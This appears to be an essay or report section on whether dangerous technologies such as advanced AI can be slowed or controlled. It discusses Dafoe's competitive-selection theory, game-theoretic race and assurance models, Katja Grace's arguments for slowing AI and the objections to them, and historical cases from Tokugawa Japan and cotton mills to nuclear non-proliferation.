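Some earlier writers, including Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, described technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Later scholars, the social constructivists, replied that inventions are shaped only by people, who argue about designs and often don't know what they will end up with. The design of the bicycle, for example, was not settled in advance. Dafoe agrees that people make all the choices, but he thinks the constructivists left long trends unexplained, such as the growth in the speed of transport and in the energy that civilisations use.

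Dafoe's explanation resembles natural selection. When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it or fit it to their own customs. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. Either way, the advantageous use spreads, even if most people would have preferred that nobody adopt it. Dafoe answers the old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

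Unlike older determinism, this view holds that the pressure to pursue a technology comes from rivals. There is no such pressure if the technology gives nobody an advantage, however ingenious it is, and people without rivals could leave even a powerful technology alone.

Dafoe describes several levels of selection. Two friends can build whatever technology they like in a workshop, but they need money to spread it, and a society organised around it must survive competition with its neighbours. He places the environment above military and economic competition, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still exhaust the land it lives on.

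The theory applies only under certain conditions, and the most prominent is the scale at which someone looks. The competitive pattern appears across many societies and over long periods, although ideas and personalities may decide everything within one laboratory over a few years. In the interview Dafoe compares the pattern to the tides. People who study ripples made by wind and thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss the observation that high water follows the Moon, even if nobody could yet explain why.

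Wars are rare, and Dafoe said that competition works largely through people who anticipate it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aircraft. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain does not base its housing policy on fear of a French invasion. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined, but said that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

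The theory is hard to test because its supporters can attribute almost any useful innovation to competition that somebody foresaw. Dafoe concedes that a critic could equally credit an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. Which explanation is right matters to campaigners because an ideology can change while the balance of power stays the same.

### How long a society can hold out

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted between 200 and 250 years. He says the regime gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. His account is probably too strong, since farmers kept using guns against animals that ate their crops, but Japanese weaponry did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steam-powered warships to open the country to trade, and said he would return with more.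 About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice could last only as long as the Western powers chose not to interfere. Wiblin adds that the sea made the choice possible, and that a country on the steppes of Asia would have had much less freedom. The case is good evidence against permanent relinquishment by one country but poor evidence against delay, because Japan's choice lasted two centuries and most campaigners would be very happy with that. A state with a hostile neighbour and a fast-moving technology should expect a much shorter delay.

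Britain's electricity supply is a less dramatic example of competition ending an arrangement that people preferred and had kept for decades. Dafoe, following the historian Thomas Hughes, says the country kept many small local systems, which suited its ideas about local democracy, until war made them too costly and it adopted a national grid. In the interview he places the change at the Second World War, but his paper refers to the First, which fits better, since Parliament voted for the grid in 1926.

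Dafoe also says that some efforts achieve nothing because they meet an equal counter-pressure, so history is not the sum of everyone's efforts. He thinks activists should look for places where their efforts will have a lasting effect. A campaign that closes one company's programme, for example, may achieve little if a competitor hires the staff and takes over the customers.

Dafoe has similar doubts about differential technology development. Anyone who could reliably see the next feasible step in a technology could build a business on it, so neglected opportunities to change the order in which technologies arrive are probably rare. Some protective work also only brings forward what companies would have paid for anyway. For example, researchers worried about safety helped to develop a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, but he suggests that the market might have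 supplied it a couple of years later without them. Dafoe still considers safety research a good bet. But if work on defences meets the same counter-pressure as work on controls, the counter-pressure alone is no reason to prefer defences.

### A game between two states

Selection explains what tends to spread, but governments can also look ahead, and a simple game shows how much difference this makes. Two states each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. Building raises a state's score by 10 and lowers its rival's by 10, so the effects cancel if both build. Building by either state also creates a chance of a disaster that lowers each state's score by 100. The table gives one state's expected score under two assumptions about that chance.

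| | 5% with one builder, 8% with two | 20% with one builder, 25% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Both build | −8 | −25 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 20 = −30 |

With the lower risks, building is always the better choice. A state that builds gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −8 instead of −15 if its rival also builds. Both states therefore build and end up with −8, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

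With the higher risks, a state that builds alone expects to lose 10, so it should hold back if its rival does. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither state gains by breaking it. But if the rival builds, a state expects to lose 30 by staying out and 25 by joining in, so it should still build if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing so.

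If *p*₁ is the chance of disaster with one builder and *p*₂ the chance with two, the conditions are:

- if the rival holds back, building pays when 10 > 100 × *p*₁, so when *p*₁ is below 10%
- if the rival builds, building pays when 10 > 100 × (*p*₂ − *p*₁), so when the second project adds less than 10 percentage points

In each case, the state compares its gain of 10 with the danger its own project adds. The first builder raises the risk from zero to 20%, while the second raises it only from 20% to 25%. A government can therefore be frightened enough to hold back when no one else is building and still join a race, since most of the danger is already there.

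The result depends on the two projects sharing most of their risk, as they might if both relied on the same flawed design. If the risks were independent, two projects with a 20% risk each would have a combined risk of 36%. The second builder would then add 16 percentage points, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Each government has to estimate these probabilities, so beliefs about risk determine which game the two are playing. If both governments move from the lower estimates to the higher ones, a promise that each had reason to break becomes one that each wants to keep as long as the other does. Research that establishes how dangerous a technology is can therefore make a control feasible, even if it doesn't make the technology safer. But both sides have to be persuaded, because a government that still believes the lower estimates will build regardless, and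 its better-informed rival, foreseeing this, will build too. Each side also has to know that the other believes the warning, but a government that wants its rival to stop has a motive to exaggerate its own alarm.

The game also shows that competitive selection can favor building where foresight favors restraint. A disaster harms both sides equally, so a state that builds alone finishes 20 ahead of its rival at any level of risk. Governments that cared only about being ahead would therefore build even at 20% and 25%. Restraint is stable at those risks only because governments also care about their absolute outcomes and can act on a danger before it arrives. Trial and error can't replace that foresight, because the first error may leave no chance to correct it.

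### Verification, payments and coalitions

If the risks are high, verification may be almost enough, because each state needs only confidence that the other is holding back. If the risks are low, a state gains 5 by building while its rival holds back, so inspection works only if discovery has consequences. Suppose the other state starts building as soon as it catches a cheat, early enough to cancel the cheat's head start. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating brings 5 × (1 − *d*) − 8 × *d*, which is negative once *d* is above 5/13, or about 38%. Inspectors could miss most violations and still deter them, provided they catch the rest in time. Inspections every six months do little good if a few weeks' lead is decisive.

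Side payments change what each state gains. With the lower risks, a state that expects to gain 5 by building alone would inflict a loss of 15 on its rival, so both would be better off if the rival paid it between 5 and 15 not to build. But the payer would still be tempted to build. A better arrangement is for each state to leave a deposit with a third party, which gives it to the other state if the depositor builds. A deposit above 5 makes mutual restraint stable, and one above 7 makes restraint the better choice even if the rival builds. In practice the payment might be trade, aid or a share in the benefits of safer research. Somebody still has to verify whether states have kept the agreement. Payments may also tempt states to start programmes in order to be paid to stop.

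A dominant coalition, a group of states strong enough to impose terms on the rest, can get a similar result with penalties. At the lower risks, a penalty greater than 5 deters a state from building alone, and one greater than 7 deters it even when another state is already building. The coalition can also reduce the gain from building, for instance by refusing to sell the necessary parts or buy the product. But its members still have to restrain one another, and outsiders may suspect them of intending to keep for themselves what they forbid to others, a common complaint about nuclear arms control.

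Discussing AI, Dafoe called global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition for a good outcome, because coordinated states could limit a technology they only partly control to the uses where it is safe. His adaptationism therefore applies to a divided world and leaves open whether the world must stay divided. Cremer and Kemp find it ironic that some existential risk researchers readily assume it must. These researchers fear that humanity will become locked into a bad future, yet they treat humanity as already locked into developing dangerous technologies.

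### When one country stops alone

Unilateral restraint can be irrational for a government and still good for the world. In this game, with the lower risks, a country that stops while its rival continues lowers its own result from −8 to −15. But it also reduces the chance of disaster from 8% to 5% and improves the two countries' combined result from −16 to −10. For an altruist who cares equally about people in both countries, only the disaster counts, because one state's gain of 10 and the other's loss of 10 cancel out.

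This conclusion depends on the two projects being equally dangerous. Suppose instead that a careful country's version carries a 5% risk of disaster and a careless country's version 15%, and that only the first version finished matters. If the careful country has a 70% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. If the careful country bans the technology at home, the careless one is certain to finish first, and the risk nearly doubles to 15% for everyone, including the people the ban was meant to protect.

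The argument is valid, but it rests on three assumptions that its users often take for granted. First, the careful country must stay careful while it is racing. If haste raises its risk to 15%, its lead gives no protection. Second, the rival must be able to finish without the careful country, which is doubtful if it has mostly been copying that country's work. Third, the rival must stay just as reckless once it is no longer racing. In this example, the ban would lower the overall risk if the rival then reduced its risk below 8%.

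Every competitor also has a motive to think of itself as the careful one. Dafoe said he joined DeepMind to advise people likely to influence AI's development and to strengthen decision-makers with the right character, and he considered the company's leaders safety-conscious and wise. He may be right about them, but people at a rival company could say the same of their own leaders, and if they all act on that belief, the race speeds up.

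A government worried about losing its lead can make its ban take effect only when named rivals adopt the same rule. A conditional ban doesn't reduce risk immediately, but the country loses little if the others refuse, and the offer shows them that an agreement is available. Fear of losing the lead is therefore a much stronger argument against an unconditional national ban than against a moratorium that several countries start together.

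### Unused weapons, ancient steam and the cotton mills

States often fail to pursue weapons that would be useful to them. Cremer and Kemp give weather modification as an example of successful coordination. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. This is evidence against the idea that states build whatever might help them in a war. It does little to weaken Dafoe's theory, because he expects strong pressure only where the advantage is large, and making it rain on a supply route was never likely to decide who survived. Governments also pass over weapons through poor judgement or lack of money, and such lapses may last only until a rival exploits them. Stronger evidence against Dafoe's theory would be a capable state going decades without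 a weapon that plainly worked and that a rival possessed.

Success in banning particular weapons is also weak evidence that states could give up a general-purpose technology. *Engines of Power*, a later paper by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, argues that the most profound military effects of technological change arguably come from such technologies, including the steam engine, electricity and the computer. A state can do without one kind of bomb and remain a great power, but doing without electricity would weaken its whole economy and its army.

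Cremer and Kemp's next example, for which they cite the historian Lewis Mumford, is that people used glass and steam engines for ceremonial purposes for centuries before putting them to practical use. Dafoe lists Mumford among the writers who treated "the Machine" as a driving force in history, but Mumford (1934), in *Technics and Civilization*, argued that moral, economic and political choices had determined the industrial economy. There is ancient evidence for steam. *The pneumatics of Hero of Alexandria* describes fountains, automata and coin-operated vessels, and an editor who was writing a history of the steam engine found many of the engine's elementary parts there.

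Hero's example shows that centuries can pass between knowing a principle and using it, even without a ban. But nobody in his time was giving up a working industrial engine, since building one would have taken better metalwork and a reason to prefer it to muscle or water. Dafoe makes a similar point about neural networks, the basis of modern AI, whose main ideas became practical only when computing became cheap. Such a delay offers no protection once the missing parts exist and a competitor puts them together.

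Steam's replacement of water power is a better challenge, because both technologies worked and manufacturers could compare them. *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (Malm 2013) examines the British cotton industry, where steam overtook water between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s. In 1784, James Watt patented an engine that could drive machinery. Two years later the Robinson brothers installed one in their mill at Papplewick, but they found the coal too expensive and returned to water power. In 1800 British cotton mills had 84 engines from Watt's firm and about a thousand water wheels.

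Malm rejects historians' usual explanations for the shift from water to steam, that water ran short or that steam became cheaper. In 1838 mills were using only 3.4% of the River Irwell's potential power. The Spodden had the highest share in use among eleven major rivers in the textile districts, at 7.2%. By one estimate for 1840, each unit of horsepower cost £86 with steam and £59 with water. A 60-horsepower steam engine was unusually powerful in the 1820s, when some water mills had 300 to 500 horsepower. Water wheels also ran more smoothly and broke down less.

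In Malm's view, the owners chose steam because it gave them power over labour. Cassegard (2016) summarises Malm's later book as arguing that an engine could stand in a large town and run at the most convenient hours, and that it let each owner avoid the collective rules and coordination that sharing a river would have required. Malm's interpretation is explicitly Marxist, and a review published by LSE calls it radical, but the evidence on cost does not depend on Marxism.

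If Malm is right, the better machine in an engineer's sense does not always win. That refutes a crude determinism in which efficiency settles everything, but not Dafoe's theory that competition selects for wealth and power. Owners adopted steam because they expected to profit from it, and the mills that relied on water power lost out even though it was cheaper and cleaner. The case even gives Dafoe some support, since a technology that each owner could use alone replaced one that required neighbours to cooperate.

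Malm's account does help the case for controls in another way, because profit depends on the law as well as on machines. Malm says that decisions by legislators and manufacturers in the 1830s ended the expansion of water power in the cotton industry. Different rules could have made a different technology profitable. A government can make a technology less competitive within its own country by taxing it, restricting it or making its owners pay for the damage it does. Nobody has that authority over rival countries, so they have to create the same incentives by agreement.

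## The view that restraint is ordinary and was dismissed too quickly

Kurzweil and Dafoe both describe a strong pressure to build whatever brings wealth or power. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, thinks people overestimate this pressure. She argued this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), a December 2022 essay for people who feared that AI could cause human extinction but, in her experience, had hardly considered trying to slow it down. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try, but she thought the first guess should be "a strong 'probably'" and that people should think for a while before ruling it out.

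She used "slowing AI" to mean reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, or halting a category of work until people can be confident it is safe. She accepted that such a halt might mean giving up some systems permanently.

### From useless machines to penicillin

Grace begins by observing that people never build most of the machines they could build, which Sandberg also noticed but found uninteresting. For example, nobody makes a machine that spreads caviar on roads, because nobody would gain from it. Grace thinks a dangerous technology can go unbuilt for the same reason. An AI system that would probably kill the people who switched it on is worth even less to them than the caviar machine, so they have no economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake.

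This covers only technologies whose makers expect to lose by them. Makers often expect to gain, because the harm will come late, fall on other people or seem unlikely. Grace therefore turns to valuable technologies and lists about ten areas, from medical research and nuclear energy to human cloning, where she guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed progress or uptake. She made the list quickly, drawing partly on a spreadsheet by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, and she wonders in passing whether some of the weapons on it are useful at all.

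One of Grace's examples directly challenges Dafoe. Grace says genetic modification of humans would make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement not to. Dafoe could reply that the advantage would take a generation to appear, so no rival has had time to exploit it.

Penicillin is a different kind of evidence, because nobody was holding it back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but by Grace's account nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939. People had repeatedly noticed over thousands of years that moulds and plants could stop infections, but had made so little use of this that Fleming's observation still counted as a discovery. In 1930 bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans, or roughly 250 in every 100,000. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think,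 since such a valuable drug went undeveloped for eleven years.

Grace got these dates from a conversation with a colleague, and they simplify the story. Chemists in London tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s and gave up because it was so unstable, so technical difficulty caused part of the delay. After a team at Oxford showed in 1940 that penicillin protected infected mice, companies took only about four years to mass-produce it, during a war. The case is good evidence that a valuable technology can be neglected for years, but much weaker evidence that people can hold one back after governments and companies have seen its value.

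Grace also makes a more general complaint, which she admits may be unfair, that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. If a halt can't last forever, they count it as no time at all, and if a rule would miss some projects, they call it worthless. This is the same mistake as inferring "control is futile" from "it will exist eventually". Real incentives are finite, so a cost or a stigma can sometimes outweigh them.

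### The double standard

The essay's best-known passage is an imaginary conversation. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they will design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. Others reply that this sounds extremely ambitious, and the first group answers that it is important and that they are very clever. A decade and a half later the first group gives up, and somebody suggests trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI. The group replies that it is not delusional and that this would mean coordinating a lot of people.

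Grace argues that people responded to the enormous difficulty of making AI safe with enormous effort, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking. She calls this a "can't do attitude" and argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, would have given up in 2005 if he had felt the same way about the technical problem. She suspects that other motives contributed too, with some people hoping that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and others disliking being on the side of the Luddites or associating "slow down" with sabotage and terrorism.

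The charge of inconsistency doesn't show that slowing AI is feasible, since a consistent person could give up on both problems. There are also reasonable grounds for judging the two differently. A small team can solve a technical problem without anyone else's consent, whereas a campaign for restraint has opponents who will spend money to defeat it. A failed campaign can also make enemies, while failed research usually wastes only the researchers' time. These differences suggest a lower return from campaigning, but someone still has to estimate how much lower. If few people had tried to slow AI, that neglect would also count in favour of campaigning under the usual framework for comparing causes.

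### Coordination without a world government

Grace thinks people imagine coordination as a single explicit global agreement that every party is tempted to break. She gives examples of people behaving alike without such an agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it and everybody knows this. People who find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones still don't wear them in the street, because it would look odd. Norms about acceptable speech can last even if few people agree with the reasons for them, because anyone who fails to enforce them risks punishment too. Countries can also adopt similar rules separately because they have similar interests or influence each other.

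The stakes in these examples are low, which limits what they prove. If one person wears a bonnet to work, no one else is harmed. Social pressure can greatly reduce the number of people working on a technology, but it rarely stops everyone, so it works best on technologies that need many skilled people or do harm gradually.

Grace also uses a game, similar to the one between two states above, to argue that a race is not the obvious description of the AI case. Each of two players can give up 1 unit to build a technology. If either builds it, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. Grace sets *p* at 50%. If the other player holds back, a player expects to lose 1 unit by building and nothing by holding back. If the other player builds, a player expects to lose 6 units by building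 too and 10 by holding back. Each should therefore do whatever the other does, as in the assurance game.

For other values of *p*, the conditions are:

- if the other player holds back, building pays when 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so when *p* is below 45%
- if the other player builds, joining in pays when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so when *p* is below 90%

If the chance of AI destroying humanity is above 90%, nobody in this game wants to build it, whatever the others do, and good information is enough to prevent it. Below 45%, the game is an ordinary arms race. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put that chance at 5–10%, which in this game would mean a race.

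Grace says the numbers are invented, and that extinction would be more than ten times as bad as having to do the research. If the disaster is instead counted as a loss of 100, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%, so two players with fears typical of researchers might well be able to hold back together. But the 90% threshold stays the same, because a rival who builds has still already created the danger. The sand example therefore applies only to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, and she says few people are. Everyone else needs some confidence about what the others will do, even if it comes from something less formal than a treaty.

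In a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace suggested that if the United States slowed down by itself, China would have good evidence that the Americans really believed in the danger. Diplomats who say that racing would benefit both sides, but promise not to race, send a weaker message. Because slowing down means giving up ground, it would be more believable than a warning from a government that is still building, though the rival might take the lead.

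### The ordinary means

Grace's examples of how to slow a technology are mostly unremarkable:

- Researchers can decline to work on it, organise colleagues who share their worries, and agree in advance on what precautions to take and when to pause.
- Funders and investors can move money from projects that produce powerful but poorly understood systems to projects that help people understand them.
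- Companies can publish less of the research that helps their competitors.
- Governments can regulate the production and trade of a necessary input, which for AI means computing hardware.
- Journals can change what they publish and how they give credit.
- Almost anyone can publicise the danger through demonstrations, articles or science fiction, or put pressure on the people doing the work.

Grace's proposal for journals is the most detailed. A journal would check a result and announce that it exists without giving the details. It would also record who found it first, release that record later, and pay the authors for taking part. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some authors sent papers to journals to establish that they were first, but asked the journals to delay publication indefinitely.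 Szilard also suggested compensating authors with money, though Grace is not sure that anyone received it. She told Hear This Idea that announcing a result without the method probably still encourages rivals, since it is easier to do something once you know it is possible. But complete secrecy would deprive the public of a warning.

Different people are well placed to use each of these means, and Grace says that anyone else can talk to those people. This is her answer to one version of the tractability objection, that governments could control a technology but altruists cannot get them to do so. She also thinks people too often ask only what their own group or country can do. For example, if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Her evidence that persuasion works is thin. She recalls strangers,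 including a driver in Santiago and a makeup artist in a shop, who were already worried about AI. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would bring a decent slowdown, but says she has little evidence for this.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, questioned the list in a comment on *Katja Grace* (peterhartree, 2022), a forum post that shared the essay. He wrote that the measures were very diverse, that many were already happening, and that only some counted as slowing AI. He would define slowing as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. Another commenter thought restraint in deployment would meet this definition, because companies that sold less would have less to spend on research. Brundage doubted this because cheaper computing had mostly come from other sources, such as investment in video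 games, and top laboratories did not yet depend on revenue from their most powerful systems.

Brundage's criticism weakens the inference that restraint is feasible because it is ordinary. Ordinary measures such as agreeing on best practice may barely affect the pace of a technology, and a hard limit on computing hardware, which would affect it a great deal, is much less ordinary. He still thought that restraint was a matter of degree and that companies could do much more of it without seriously damaging their interests.

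### Speeding up and slowing down

Grace returned to the subject in *We can prevent progress* (Grace, 2026). She objects to the word "progress" because it suggests that new tools and a better life are the same thing, although part of the dispute is whether a particular tool would make life better. She then asks what sceptics think happens when somebody tries to slow a technology. They may believe that funding, regulation and the cost of inputs don't affect its pace, or that decision-makers will never use them to slow it. She also asks whether sceptics think technology can be sped up and, if so, how that differs from slowing it.

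The question is awkward for people who raise money to accelerate research, and for supporters of differential technology development, who have to believe that money can make defences arrive sooner. Grace told Hear This Idea that people who call AI unstoppable often also complain about how much the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, holds up. According to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while people who study and promote progress see it as fragile and in need of protection. Even on the effective altruists' view, opposing progress with full effort might delay it by "a decade or two", which is a long time to prepare.

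A sceptic's best answer is Sandberg's point that one willing funder can start a project, but a ban has to bind everyone. This is true of stopping a technology but much less true of slowing it. If one of ten equal funders leaves a field, the field loses a tenth of its money, which should slow it by roughly as much as an eleventh funder would speed it up. The other funders might make up the loss, but if they respond to one another like that, they might also cut back when a new funder arrives. Grace adds that if sceptics mean only that nobody can halt a technology completely, slowing it a lot would generally be enough.

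They might also say that the FDA aims to make medicines safe and that the delay is a side effect. Grace would be happy to treat AI the same way.

### Objections about feasibility

Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected that pushing for regulation would lead AI researchers to see the safety community as enemies, much as Balwit feared that calling for a pause would make longtermists lose their influence. Grace replies that governments do slow research that cures diseases, as her list shows. On the second point, she notes that many AI researchers are worried themselves, and that people outside the safety community could campaign instead. She objects to calling a campaign a betrayal, and says the honest description is "we might get punished".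 Campaigners who expect punishment still have to weigh it, whether or not they deserve it.

A commenter on *We can prevent progress* accepted that people can stop or delay some technologies but gave three reasons why AI is probably not one of them. The danger has little political salience, no scientific consensus behind it and no concrete example that would convince an outsider. Any policy that prevented superintelligence would probably have massive economic costs. Such a policy would also need fast global coordination. According to the commenter, nothing on Grace's list faced all three problems. For example, the thalidomide disaster had made the dangers of medicines obvious, and reactor meltdowns had done the same for nuclear power.

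A participant in the same discussion distinguished giving up future benefits from damaging the existing economy. Many of Grace's cases involved giving up future benefits and fewer involved damaging the economy, but nobody was proposing to take away today's language models. The participant also found plenty of precedents for coordination, which left public and scientific opinion as the crux. On that point, they called the objection a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it amounts to saying that arguments that have not won yet cannot win. They added that awareness was already fairly high and rising fast.

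The reply is right that opinion can change, and a fixed score for political salience is a poor guide to a campaign meant to raise it. But finding a precedent for overcoming each obstacle separately doesn't show that people can overcome all of them together. Costly measures need broad support, and quick international action needs it in several countries at once, so weak support makes the other two obstacles worse. Still, almost any new case will combine difficulties that no earlier one did, so the lack of an exact precedent lowers the odds of success but doesn't rule it out.

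### Objections about desirability

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, set feasibility aside and gave two reasons to doubt that slowing AI would help. One was that a slowdown could create an overhang, a stock of cheaper hardware and more efficient methods that builds up while developers hold back. When they resume, AI could advance in a leap, making it easier for a system with bad goals to take over. This is a good argument against rules that delay only the largest projects or the release of finished systems, but a weaker one against limits on hardware and on research into better methods, which would stop some of the stock from building up. Grace conceded on the podcast Hear This Idea that slowing the consequences of AI without slowing its underlying improvement could make things worse.

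Shah also worried that restrictions would fall mainly on careful developers. Public pressure might restrain companies that have safety teams and talk openly about the danger, but miss companies that say they are only building powerful tools. Grace thinks the developer's character matters little if nobody knows how to make the technology safe. That answer works for people who expect disaster from any developer. People who think a careful developer would be much safer than a careless one need a rule that applies to what a company builds, whatever the company calls it.

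Another commenter on *We can prevent progress* wrote that slowing AI is valuable only if it does not also slow safety work, and suspected that American regulation would slow safety work more. Grace had argued in 2022 that regulators need not understand a technology to slow it, because it is easier to obstruct something than to make it run well. That supports her case that slowing AI is feasible, but it also strengthens the commenter's objection, since clumsy rules can obstruct safety research too. Part of her answer is that laws, public opinion and relations between countries also change with time, so a delay can be useful even if safety research does not catch up with the technology at all. The delay would be a net loss only if the harm to safety research outweighed the gains from those other changes.

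Some readers agreed with slowing AI but wanted to do it later. One guessed that a year of safety research on advanced systems might be worth ten years on the systems of 2022, and expected support to grow once the dangers were plain. In the interview, Grace replied to similar points that an early slowdown would give people practice and show that it can be done. She also thought it would be easier before particular people were a year away from making fortunes. Her interviewer worried that early alarms would use up trust. Grace compared using social capital to placing a bet, because campaigners end up with more of it if they turn out to be right.

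A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, later called the 2022 essay one of the most important posts of its year. The reviewer thought most of its arguments were good, and reported that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time the essay appeared. If so, Grace's complaint that people refused to think about slowing AI describes the years before 2022 better than the years since.

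The reviewer objected to how people had campaigned to slow AI. The reviewer wrote that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, so there should be a very strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. Yet the arguments that had won support for slowing AI were often about jobs, copyright, disinformation or romantic relationships, and arguments like those would count against a great deal of harmless technology. Campaigners who allied with people who held such views might start to confuse their allies' beliefs with their own.

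Grace had anticipated part of this. She wrote that refusing one terrible technology is no more Luddite than refusing radioactive toothpaste, and she regarded slowing dangerous technology as the robustly good choice, which needs less elaborate justification than racing. The reviewer starts from the opposite presumption, and which presumption should prevail depends on how likely and how bad the danger is. But Grace also counted on broad public dislike to slow dangerous technology, noting that people had held back genetic engineering without understanding it. That kind of opposition can't be relied on to affect only the technologies that deserve it.

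Shah also gave a reason he described as specific to himself, which was that his time was limited and he thought it better spent on techniques for making AI safe than on trying to prevent AI. Of these objections, only this one compares restraint with another use of the same effort, as the fourth premise of the tractability objection requires. It may well be right for a skilled technical researcher, but a lawyer, a diplomat or a donor would have to make the comparison again.

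## Weapons that were banned, abandoned or never built

Grace was right to wonder whether some of the weapons on her list were useful. The absence of a weapon that was useless, or that nobody could make work, is poor evidence that states can give up one that works. Judging a case therefore requires knowing who wanted the weapon, whether it was technically ready, who decided against it, how anyone checked that others complied, how long the restraint lasted, and what else could explain the restraint.

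### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might get nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine countries have them now. But Kennedy was trying to alarm people, and his own Defense Department expected far fewer new nuclear states. Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe a department memo from earlier that year that predicted eight, for a total of twelve. It listed cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, foreign reactions and moral pressure as factors that might deter other countries. The outcome is better than the memo predicted, but by much less than a comparison with Kennedy's warning suggests.

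Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one (sixteen in another version of Bleek's summary), and ten obtained weapons they could deliver. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 programmes and says that they abandoned most of them.

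That total includes countries that only considered getting a weapon. On Bleek's larger count, 14 of the 31 countries explored the idea and went no further. Of the 17 that launched a programme, 10 got a weapon, so a state that seriously tried was more likely than not to succeed. Most of the countries that held back did so early, when they had little to lose by stopping.

Some countries ended their nuclear weapons programs even though they could probably have continued. Sweden had the scientists and much of the equipment for a bomb when it dropped the idea in the 1960s. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, but Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* doesn't count them as former possessors because they never had operational control of the weapons.

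Each government formally made its own decision to stop, but many did so under pressure. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite gives the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate that encouraged governments to forgo the weapons or restrain their programmes. Sandberg also thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law. For example, South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection, and in the 1970s it pressed both to stop. Other cases hardly count as restraint. Iraq's programme ended after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War and inspectors dismantled what they found, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007.

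Japan and Germany are a harder test for Dafoe's theory, since both could have built a bomb but have gone without one for decades while rivals had it. Dafoe could reply that they lost little by going without because they were under American nuclear protection. This is a good reply, but he would have to accept that an alliance can remove much of the competitive pressure. Sweden is an even harder test, because it also went without a bomb but had no formal guarantee of protection from the nuclear-armed Soviet Union across the Baltic. Its leaders did, however, privately expect American help in a war.

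The main check on compliance is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which requires members without nuclear weapons to open their nuclear sites to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An earlier American plan to put all nuclear technology under international control had failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports an argument that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The inspections have had serious failures. Iraq hid a large weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

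The treaty's effect is hard to judge, because the governments most willing to sign were often those least interested in a bomb. South Africa had other reasons to disarm. Its white minority government felt safer because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and it was about to lose power.

The treaty is in poor shape in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and President Trump said the aim was to keep Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. In May a four-week conference to review the NPT ended without agreement, the third failure in a row, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Negotiators had watered down the text repeatedly. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists what they had removed:

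- a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations
- any concern about North Korea's nuclear programme
- a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February

A failed conference doesn't end a treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and the NPT remained in force after both.

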